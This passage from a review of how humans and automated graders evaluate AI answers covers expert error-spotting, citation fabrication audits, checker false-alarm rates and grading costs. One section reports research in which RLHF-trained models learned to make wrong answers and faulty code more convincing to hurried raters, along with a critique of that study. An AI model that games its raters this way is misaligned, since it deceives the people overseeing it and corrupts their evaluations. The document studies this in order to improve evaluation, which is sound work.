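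The experiments with journal reviewers also didn't measure the false alarm rate, or how often reviewers criticise sound passages, because they counted only the planted errors that reviewers found. Farrow and colleagues could compare each flawed answer with its original. A fair comparison of clinicians and automated graders would give both the same answers, some flawed and some not, with nothing highlighted. The study of physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients, mentioned earlier, comes closest to testing clinicians this way.

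## What experts check and what they overlook

The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in the test papers. That figure doesn't show whether a reviewer never looked for an error or read the faulty passage closely and still didn't recognise it. Researchers can learn more by watching people grade and asking them to think aloud.

### Scientists judging answers about their own papers

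For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, a study from the University of Minnesota and NASA, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues began by listing errors to expect. Two scientists then wrote 68 questions about their own papers, one scientist's on noise from moving air and the other's on testing materials without damaging them. An AI system answered by retrieving passages from the papers and passing them to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was already old when the study appeared in 2026. The two scientists commented on every answer. They and a model developer then labelled the faults, and the full team, which included a third scientist, merged the labels into a final list of 20 error patterns in seven categories.

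The scientists and the developer shared 20 of the 49 original labels. Another 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. Several of the developer's labels were for material the system had failed to extract, such as a figure, a table or a whole section. The scientists paid more attention to the effect on a reader, with labels such as "misleading due to minor omission". One question was about how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The answer left out the main test, which came first and taught the team most of its lessons. The developer recorded missing information, while the scientist also recorded a chronology error. However, the developer worked from the scientists' written comments, so the comparison doesn't show which errors a developer would have found alone.

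Ten other scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then tested the list. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. In a two-hour session they read the system's answers for the first time, thinking aloud. They first criticised the answers however they liked, then reviewed them again using more than 30 questions based on the list, such as whether every detail of a citation was correct.

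| Error in the answers | Experts who reported it unprompted | Experts who reported it with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Gets details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Is too wordy | 8 | 0 |
| Ignores a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Invents page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invents citation details | 1 | 8 |

The last column seems to count only new reports, which would explain the zeros. The figure of eight is slightly uncertain because only five of these experts appear in the paper's text, but even five would be more than for any other error in the second pass. The table counts experts rather than errors, so someone who caught one misinterpretation and missed three others would still count as having reported it. The study therefore can't show what share of the errors the experts missed.

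### An easy check that experts skipped

Only one of the 10 experts set out to check the citations, although references are easy to look up and at least some of these were to papers the experts had written. Others came across mistakes by chance. For example, one scientist noticed an error in their own name.

The same people who skipped easy checks of citation details willingly did much harder ones. They compared the answers with the papers, tested the numbers and equations, and in one case checked whether a statement came from the main text or a figure. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts didn't know language models invent citation details and found it a burden to check every detail in a short session. The experts may also have cared more about whether the science was right than about a wrong page number.

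The list helped with citations. It also had items on invented numbers and misused technical terms, but no expert reported a new case of either. There may have been few to find, or the experts may have missed them again. In the free reading, experts reported invented equations, false technical properties and false statements about the wider field. The list covered none of these at that stage, so graders who worked only from it might have missed them all. The experts also found the list tiring to use.

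Every expert read the answers freely first and then used the list, and no comparison group read the answers twice without it. A second reading alone might have turned up some of the invented details. But it would not easily explain why experts improved so much more on citations than on other errors that few people had reported, such as a paper left out of the answer. The study covered only 10 experts from one research centre and one weak system, so the exact numbers matter less than the size of this contrast. A newer system would probably make fewer of these errors, so graders would see them less often, but that would not necessarily change whether graders check for them.

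### Errors that take a specialist to see

One scientist asked what a diffractive optic is. The system's answer was that it alters light through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". All four processes are real and the sentence sounds like a textbook, but it omits diffraction, the process that makes the device work. An attentive outsider might notice that the device is named after the missing process, but wouldn't know whether the omission mattered.

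Another question concerned rotor noise from blade-vortex interaction (BVI), which happens when a rotor blade meets the swirling air left by an earlier blade. The system expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem", an error anyone could catch because those initials would be BVP. The answer then discussed monopole noise, which comes from the blade pushing air aside, but BVI noise is dipole noise, which comes from changing forces on the blade. A grader has to know the theory of rotor noise to see that the answer was about the wrong sound.

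Some answers failed even though every statement in them was correct. The scientist who had asked about diffractive optics also asked how they are made, and the system described their properties and uses instead. The scientist accepted that nothing in the answer was wrong, but it didn't explain how to make them. A grader who checked each claim separately would have passed it.

The free reading probably overstates how many substantive errors experts catch in ordinary grading, because these experts were grading answers about their own papers. They knew the main point, which section an answer had ignored and what the numbers should have been. A cardiologist grading advice about kidney disease has less knowledge to check the answer against.

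Some complaints were not about errors. Some experts wanted full technical detail, while others found the same level of detail wordy. Most liked it when the system admitted that it lacked information, but some found this frustrating when they expected a definite answer. Experts also reconsidered some criticisms after deciding that their own question had been ambiguous.

### Confident wording

Developers also collect ratings from non-experts who work quickly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors from such raters. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. For some responses, hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked the responses for several types of error, including factual ones. The researchers then carefully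 marked a sample themselves, acting as the experts.

| Tone | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of responses | 12.5% of responses |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found an error rate about twice as high in the authoritative responses as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found one less than a third as high. If the sample was representative and every response the crowdworkers marked as faulty was faulty, they caught 57% of the faulty cautious responses and only 9% of the faulty authoritative ones.

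The researchers' percentages are uncertain. They match counts of 6 errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, so the doubling could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could see the tone of each response. In their first experiment, they combined four crowdworkers' marks by majority vote. If they did the same here, an error that only one person noticed wouldn't have counted, which would explain part of the gap. But the crowdworkers' shortfall on authoritative responses is too large for these problems to explain fully.

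The crowdworkers' instructions named factual errors and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers probably lacked time. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. The researchers weren't specialists in the products or household tasks either, so they probably found more errors because they took more care.

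General impressions also affected the crowdworkers' marks. When Hosking and colleagues showed them a response written for a different request, the crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that people judging chatbot answers confused correctness with relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. The researchers changed the scoring forms along with the tasks, however, so the forms may have contributed to that increase.

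### Persuasive answers and short time limits

If raters reward confident mistakes, a model trained on their ratings could learn to make its mistakes more convincing. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

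Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it. The researchers trained the reading model both with a reward model made for the task and with a general one based on chatbot users' preferences.

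| Task | Time limit | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct. In the reading task, readers accepted more than half of the wrong answers written after RLHF, which is worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes in both conditions and earned $3 instead of $1.50 for a correct judgment. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

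After RLHF, the raters' usual methods stopped working. Before it, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. The students checking programs tended to look for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and then try a few simple tests. After RLHF, the faulty programs contained fewer of these mistakes, were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed a student's first test.

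The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which would take most adults around 15 minutes to read. The readers had three minutes, so they could do little more than search for sentences that seemed to support the argument.

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and later work has weakened part of Wen and colleagues' conclusion. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the training code for the reading task and found that it cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model's input left out the passage entirely. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

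Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on details of the set-up.

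Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They argued that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They still maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

This dispute is about why the models became persuasive. It casts doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but not on the finding that hurried readers accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers once the arguments for them were persuasive. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would accept wrong answers from the repaired model.

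People can also readily accept wrong answers that come without an argument. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants saw answers without explanations or sources. They agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the correct ones, and spent less time on the wrong ones, about 53 seconds compared with 63. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so these rates don't apply to questions in general. But the results suggest that readers check an answer less when it fits a misconception they already hold.

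### Expertise, time and a prompt to look

A grader needs expertise to recognise an error, time to reach the evidence, and a reason to look in the right place. Having one doesn't supply the others. A layperson can't learn from the question "Are technical terms used correctly?" that BVI noise is a dipole effect, and three extra hours wouldn't help much unless spent studying acoustics. Scientists with decades of acoustics research behind them still didn't check the authors' names in a citation.

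How much expertise a grader needs depends on where the evidence is. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers. They didn't need specialist training because the evidence was in the passage. But a grader needs medical knowledge to notice that the Drug X answer omits the liver warning, and a specialist who notices might still not look up Smith's paper.

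People also do better when errors stand out. According to *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, and a clinician who was at the consultation knows what the patient said. A grader reading a fluent answer about an unfamiliar study has neither advantage.

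A prompt to look, from a checklist, a colleague or a machine's verdict, is the easiest of the three to add, but it may also change the grade. In Hosking and colleagues' study, some crowdworkers marked specific errors and then gave an overall score, while a separate group gave only the score. The first group's scores followed the marked errors more closely. The researchers attribute this to the list of errors, which may have led people to give those faults more weight. Some of the difference would have arisen anyway, because the same people gave the first group's scores and marked the errors. Still, an expert's overall grade given with a checklist may not be comparable with one given without it.

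Leaving out prompts can also inflate agreement between experts. If two of the nine scientists who reported no invented citation details in the free reading had graded the same answer, they would have agreed about its citations. An automated grader that correctly flagged the invented details would then have appeared wrong.

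## Checking references: existence, details and support

When an automated grader flags a citation as invented and every expert overlooked it, searching a few databases can usually show whether the grader is right. Surface checks are also easier to tell apart from substantive ones in references than in any other part of a long answer, because a lookup shows whether the cited work exists and its details match, but only reading the work shows whether it supports the claim.

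### Invented references in published papers

Much of the evidence on invented references comes from academic conferences, because their papers are public and anyone can look up what they cite. The startup GPTZero ran its citation checker on the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 confirmed fabrications in 53 papers, about 1% of those checked. These papers were accepted after at least three reviewers had evaluated each one, which fits the earlier finding that experts rarely check citations unless something prompts them.

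Some fabrications were crude, such as a reference to a paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others". Others combined real parts. One gave the title of a real paper on recommending products, but listed a famous paper's authors, year and conference, from a different subject. A reader who searched for the title would have found a real paper and might not have checked the other details.

GPTZero's checker probably missed some. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 467 faulty citations from real manuscripts, and it caught 338 (72%). These included real papers cited with wrong details, so its catch rate for invented papers alone could be higher or lower.

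A larger audit shows how much checking an automated search can leave for people to do. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. A program extracted about 742,000 citations, selected those that mentioned the field's main venues or the preprint server arXiv, and searched several databases for each title. It flagged the 4,104 citations that had no close match, which came from 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked the flagged papers by hand, moving to the next paper as soon as they found one invented reference. They confirmed invented references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

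Nine out of ten flagged papers therefore had no citation that was confirmed as invented. Many of the false flags came from software that misread a PDF, or from titles that differed slightly from the database record. Such errors rarely happen several times in one paper. Only 5% of the papers with a single flagged citation contained an invented one, compared with 77% of those with four or more. But a conference couldn't save much work by checking only the papers with many flags, because two-thirds of the 295 had just one or two.

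Wrongly flagging a reference as invented is harmful when the penalty is severe. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) treats invented references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them (ICLR, 2025). It screened submissions to its 2026 conference automatically and later reported that the system had "a significant false positive rate" (ICLR, 2026). For example, the system flagged references to foreign-language papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, checked the flagged references first, and the program chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal.

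The Association for Computational Linguistics took a similar approach to papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. An automated system flagged possible problems, experts reviewed every flag, and the ACL rejected more than 100 papers. The ACL said the rule applies whether a person or a language model wrote the reference. Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties, because authors can copy a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without knowing it. A lookup can't show how a reference to a nonexistent paper got into the manuscript.

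### How much effort each error takes to find

The conference audits can't measure how many invented references they missed, since nobody knows the true number. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on references known to be genuine or not. Their benchmark has 2,526 references, 1,036 of them genuine. The rest are mostly genuine references that the researchers altered, plus some that a language model invented and 108 from real incidents. The researchers sorted the errors into three tiers by the effort a person would need to find them.

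| Tier | Work needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One lookup, or none | A conference that doesn't exist, a publication date in the future, a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) that leads nowhere |
| 2 | Comparing several details | Real authors with an invented title, another paper's author list, a real DOI that leads to a different work |
| 3 | A thorough search or careful reasoning | A title one or two words different from a real one, a realistic paper that doesn't exist |

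The tiers don't match how hard the errors are for language models to catch. Most models caught nearly all the first-tier errors, but almost every model did worst on author lists taken from another paper (second tier) and slightly altered titles (third tier). Catching either error requires exact details, which a person can get from the database record but a model working from memory may only approximate.

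The next table gives results for seven of the checkers on the main test set. The detection rate is the share of faulty references that the checker flagged. The last column shows the share of flags that would be correct if 2% of references were faulty, the rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. This column doesn't come from the study's main results.

| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct flags if 2% are faulty |
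|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| Two-stage checker | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

GPT-5.1 found more of the faulty references when it had access to databases instead of relying on memory, but it also raised more false alarms. The increase was much larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose false alarm rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it could call a reference-checking program.

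Kim and colleagues found that a model with these tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned no match. But every database lacks some genuine papers, and their gaps differ. Suppose that each of three databases is missing 10% of genuine papers, independently of the others. A checker that flags a reference when any of the three has no record will flag 27% of genuine papers (1 − 0.9³), while one that flags it only when all three have no record will flag 0.1% (0.1³). Real gaps overlap more than this, because an obscure paper may be missing everywhere, but how a checker combines its lookups still matters a great deal.

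The two-stage checker avoids much of this problem. A program with fixed rules first compares each reference with the databases and labels it verified, faulty or uncertain. Only the uncertain references go to a language model, Sonnet 4.6, which can make up to five further lookups. References that neither stage can resolve count as faulty.

Kim and colleagues treat the two-stage result as an upper bound because they developed the first-stage program alongside the benchmark's list of errors. The program may do worse on errors that aren't on the list. On a second set of references, the two-stage checker's false alarm rate was higher, at 5.8%.

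### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a conference receives papers with 10,000 references in total, and 200 of them, or 2%, are faulty. Claude Opus 4.7 would flag 90.6% of the 200, which is about 181, and 15.4% of the 9,800 genuine references, which is about 1,509. Of its 1,690 flags, only 11% would be correct. The two-stage checker would flag 198 faulty references and 363 genuine ones, so about 35% of its 561 flags would be correct. The general formula, for a fabrication rate *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, is:

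share of correct flags = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When faulty references are rare, the false alarm rate matters more than small gains in detection. Raising Opus 4.7's detection rate from 90.6% to 100% would increase the share of its flags that are correct by about one percentage point. Halving its false alarm rate would raise that share to about 19%.

The 2% rate of invented references may be too high for published papers. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged only 0.55% of the citations it extracted, and most of its flags were wrong, although it examined only some of the citations closely. At a rate of 0.5%, about 3% of Opus 4.7's flags and about 12% of the two-stage checker's would be correct. An AI system that writes references from memory could have a much higher rate. If a fifth of its references were invented, 60% of Opus 4.7's flags would be correct, so Opus 4.7 could be useful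 for grading that system even though it is nearly useless for screening conference papers.

False alarms also add up within a single paper. A paper with 40 genuine references would get about six false flags on average from Opus 4.7 and 1.5 from the two-stage checker. If the two-stage checker's errors were independent, 78% of such papers would get at least one false flag, so a conference that rejected every flagged paper would reject most of them.

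Some checkers' error rates also vary with the date of the test, the prompt and the age of the references. Kim and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 through the same commercial service in May and September 2026, and its false alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. Changing the wording of the prompt moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though it hardly affected the ranking of the models. Many models also flagged genuine papers merely because they were recent. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate reached 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 had made the same mistake with medical studies in the planted-error experiments. A checker therefore needs testing on the kind of references it will judge, and retesting when the service behind it changes.

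Not everyone would call a reference fabricated if it cites a real paper but names the wrong conference. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on real works with wrong details as false accusations, a different checker ranked first. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, avoid having to call such references either real or fabricated by using three labels: exact, minor error (a real paper with wrong details) and major error (no matching paper). Their system finds the closest real publication, then has a language model compare the two records instead of judging from memory. It correctly labelled 88.9% of the references in a physics test set, 5.7 percentage points more than the best language model given only a prompt. A reader can usually find the intended paper despite a minor error, so a grader might reasonably deduct less for one.

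### How automated graders judge support

To judge whether an answer's sources support it, an automated grader has to split the answer into claims, pair each claim with its citations, fetch the cited text and decide whether that text backs the claim. A mistake in any of the first three steps can make the result wrong.

Pairing claims with citations is hard because it can be unclear how much text a citation covers. If an answer reads, "Drug X halves relapse in adults. Most patients tolerate it well (Smith 2021)," Smith may be the source for both sentences or only for the second. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This often matches how language models cite, but when it doesn't, a citation fails the check for a claim it was never meant to support.

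A grader may also miss the evidence because a paywall blocks the source, or because it reads only the beginning of a long paper when the evidence is often in the middle. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that cutting sources to a fixed length makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters when checking whether a source was on the right topic. This probably did less harm, since the opening of a page usually makes the topic clear.

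Matching words is not enough to judge whether a source supports a claim. Goo and colleagues measured how much vocabulary scientific claims shared with passages that people had labelled as supporting or refuting them. On a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical vocabulary), the overlap was about 0.06 for both supporting and refuting passages.

Onweller and colleagues checked the citations in reports that 14 models with web search wrote in response to questions from two existing benchmarks. They tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the topic of the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. A language model did the second and third checks. Among the 11 commercial models, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% supported the facts. GPT-5.4 had one broken link in 2,159 checks, and a reader who clicked on its citations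 and glanced at the pages would have found almost nothing wrong, yet its sources supported the facts only 48% of the time.

More searching seemed to make the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. They suggest that models confuse facts from different sources when combining many of them. Longer research may also lead a model to make more detailed claims, which a single page is less likely to support in full. The figures at the lowest limit may be based on very few citations, since GPT-5.4's exact figure was 78.6%, which matches 11 out of 14.

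The gap between relevance and support is too large to dismiss, but its exact size depends on the automated grader. The researchers instructed the grader to count a claim as unsupported if the source contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the grader was unsure. They reviewed 50 to 100 of the grader's judgments by hand to adjust it, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

### Physicians, researchers and lenient graders

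Two studies that compared an automated grader with experts seem to conflict. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Communications*) describes SourceCheckup, a system that generates medical questions, collects answers with sources from the models under test, splits the answers into statements and checks each statement against the sources. Across seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. All the models are now old, so these rates are more dated than the method.

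In Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article about an earlier version of the study, the researchers compare the grader, GPT-4, with physicians who reviewed hundreds of statements and their sources. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. In one error the system found, a model claimed that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone and cited a paper that had concluded the opposite.

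Hwang and colleagues got a less reassuring result in a follow-up to their main study of research reports. Fifteen researchers in AI and language processing judged 80 claims from the reports, each shown with its citations and excerpts from the sources. They could call a claim fully supported only if the sources backed every part of it. The automated grader agreed with them on 69% of these judgments, and on 75% of judgments about whether an individual citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the grader rated the claim fully supported and the researcher did not.

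The errors mostly went one way, so they would not cancel out in a system's average. With a 31% disagreement rate split 85 to 15, the automated grader's rate of full support would be about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers' rate.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

- SourceCheckup counted a statement as supported if at least one source in the answer backed it. Hwang and colleagues required support for every part of the claim, which gives a grader more chances to overlook a missing qualification.
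- The medical study compared GPT-4 with a consensus of physicians, but compared the physicians with one another as individuals. As in the Japanese rubric study, this favours the machine.
- Some of the older medical models invented many of their links. If the physicians' sample included sources that were plainly irrelevant, those cases would have been easy for everyone. The research reports came from systems that mostly cited relevant papers, so the grader had to judge finer points.
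- The researchers often found claims from Elicit, one of the six systems, confusing. Without Elicit, agreement rose from 69% to 75% on full support and from 75% to 81% on individual citations.

Neither study tested these explanations, but the first is the most plausible reason for the grader's leniency. A study in which a drug reduced relapse in severe cases supports part of a claim about all adults, and a grader may treat partial support as enough. Hwang and colleagues don't report how often two researchers agreed about the same claim. If they agreed only 70% of the time, the grader's 69% would be about as good as another researcher's, but that wouldn't explain why its errors were so heavily skewed toward leniency.

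### The same answers, graded by five checkers

Automated graders differ so much in strictness that a rate of unsupported citations means little unless the reader knows which grader produced it. Goo and colleagues ran five automated graders on the same set of cited answers about scientific literature. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient grader to about 18% with the strictest.

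To find out what caused this range, they also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had already labelled. The table shows results for three of the five checkers.

| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another | 25% | 97% |

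On the labelled pairs, the most lenient checker accepted nearly half of the unsupported claims, while the strictest, DeBERTa-NLI, rejected three-quarters of the supported ones. So when a strict checker flags many citations as unsupported, most of those flags may be false alarms. But these error rates don't carry over directly to the AI answers. DeBERTa-NLI flagged 18% of the citations there, and it would have flagged far more if it had again rejected three-quarters of the supported claims. The labelled pairs must have been harder, or at least different.

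High overall agreement can hide this problem. On 300 cited sentences, three of the checkers largely agreed about which citations were supported but agreed little about which were not. Goo and colleagues measured the second kind of agreement between two checkers by doubling the number of citations both flagged and dividing by the total number of flags from the two. The scores ranged from only 0.27 to 0.30. If two checkers each flagged 30 of the 300 citations and had 9 flags in common, for example, they would score 0.30. They would agree on 258 citations, or 86%, but each would accept 21 of the 30 citations the other flagged. A person reviewing the flagged citations would get a largely different list from each checker.

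Tuning a checker solves this only if the tuning examples resemble real mistakes. Goo and colleagues set a threshold for AttrScore-3B to catch 90% of mismatched citations, which they made by pairing answers with irrelevant passages from the same paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported, where the passage was usually on the right topic. Resetting the threshold with harder examples restored the 90% catch rate, but the checker then flagged more sound citations, which people would have to review.

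These differences also limit comparisons between studies. Onweller and colleagues' rates for the commercial models imply that 23% to 61% of citations were unsupported, compared with 3% to 18% in Goo and colleagues' study. But Goo and colleagues gave their AI systems a fixed set of passages, while Onweller and colleagues let theirs search the web. The studies also used different graders and rules for pairing claims with sources. We can't tell from the published rates which group of systems cites more faithfully.

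### What support doesn't settle

A source can support a claim and still be unreliable. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health information, distinguishes three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. To answer the last question, the article recommends looking at the study's design, how current it is, which people it covers and the authority of the institution behind it.

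A grader that judges only whether a paper supports a sentence can give full marks to a sentence whose evidence is weak or doesn't apply to the reader. For example, an AI answer could say, "In a 12-week trial of patients with severe illness, Drug X halved relapse (Smith 2021)." The paper exists, its details are right and it supports every word. But the trial may not apply to a reader with a mild form of the illness, and if it had only 40 patients, the result may have been luck.

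Goo and colleagues confirmed that their checker measures something different from correctness. They ran it on 843 questions about medical studies, each labelled yes or no according to the study's conclusion. Its verdicts agreed with the labels barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.02). They had expected this because the checker assesses whether a passage matches a claim, not whether an answer to a medical question is right.

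A claim can also be correct when the cited source doesn't support it. In one of SourceCheckup's examples, a model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older design that sends current in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic machines, which send current both ways and use less energy. Resuscitation guidelines recommended 360 joules for the older machines, so the advice was sound, and an evaluation that treats every unsupported claim as false would misclassify it.

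Selective citation is even harder to detect, because no single reference is wrong. Goo and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the cited evidence as a whole justifies a claim once contradictory studies are considered. An answer that accurately cited three small favourable trials and left out a large unfavourable one would score 100% for both citation precision and citation recall.

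## The time and money that expert checking takes

A specialist can take hours to find an unfavourable trial that an answer left out. In two studies with known costs, each expert judgment cost about $8 to $16. That is affordable for a single answer, but an evaluation may need thousands of judgments, and even $16 doesn't pay for enough time to read the cited papers.

### Grading health advice in Rwanda

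A 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* compared the cost of having clinicians and automated graders do the same work. Six clinicians graded 524 pairs of questions and answers on 11 criteria, at about $9.17 per query. Automated grading was 75 times cheaper, at roughly 12 cents per query. At those rates, grading all 524 pairs costs about $4,800 with clinicians and $64 with automated graders.

The pairs came from an earlier project, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), which collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts and compared answers from five language models with those of local clinicians. At $9.17 per answer, grading one model's answers to every question would cost about $51,000, and grading all five models' would cost about $257,000.

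Grading an answer seems to have cost about 1.7 times as much as writing one. A general practitioner's answer in the earlier project cost an average of $5.43, according to The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty charity. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate studies and the grading price may cover more than one clinician's time. The difference is still plausible, because a grader has to read the whole answer and make 11 decisions about it.

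The cheaper grades were also less reliable. The best model matched the clinicians on only 4 of the 11 criteria. An evaluator could use the model for those 4 and pay clinicians for the other 7. If the clinicians' cost fell in proportion to the number of criteria, the total would be about $5.96 per query, a saving of 35%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the clinicians would still have to read every question and answer.

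The automated graders missed demographic bias, among other things. Answers are biased in this sense if they differ because of the patient's sex, age or ethnicity without a medical reason. Suppose a man with chest pain gets advice from a model to go to hospital at once, but a woman with the same symptoms gets advice to rest and see how she feels tomorrow. A grader who sees only the answer given to the woman may notice that it is unsafe, but can't tell that a man would have received better advice. An experienced clinician might suspect bias because they have seen women's symptoms dismissed before.

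Testing a grader on bias is also expensive if biased answers are rare. If 2% of answers are biased, 524 pairs contain only about 10 examples, too few to show how often a grader misses bias. Finding 100 examples would require grading about 5,000 pairs, which would cost roughly $46,000.

### What a more detailed judgment costs

Hwang and colleagues paid experts an average of $31 an hour to compare research reports. Each ranking of three reports counts as three pairwise judgments, so a pair costs a third as much as a ranking.

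| What the expert did | Time for three reports | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the reports by overall preference | 45–50 minutes | $7.75–$8.61 |
| Also judged relevance, coverage and citations | 90 minutes | $15.50 |

These prices slightly understate the cost of the judgments, because not every judgment adds new information. If an expert prefers report A to B, and B to C, the choice between A and C is already settled. The main comparison, with two experts ranking reports for each of 200 questions, would have taken about 320 hours and cost about $9,800.

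The experts had an extra 40 to 45 minutes for the more detailed task. For each of the three reports, they flagged irrelevant passages, rated coverage, and gave four more ratings for qualities such as organisation and flow. They also chose five to eight central claims per report, or 15 to 24 in total, and compared them with excerpts from the cited sources. Even if they had spent all the extra time on these claims, they would have had at most three minutes for each. That is enough time to read an excerpt, but not to find out whether the study's methods limit the claim or whether later research contradicts it.

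The experts' detailed ratings helped to explain the automated grader's scores for separate qualities, such as coverage. But averaging those ratings, instead of using a simple preference, raised the grader's overall agreement with both near-experts and deep experts by less than two percentage points. A developer who only wants to know which system is better therefore has little reason to pay double for detailed ratings.

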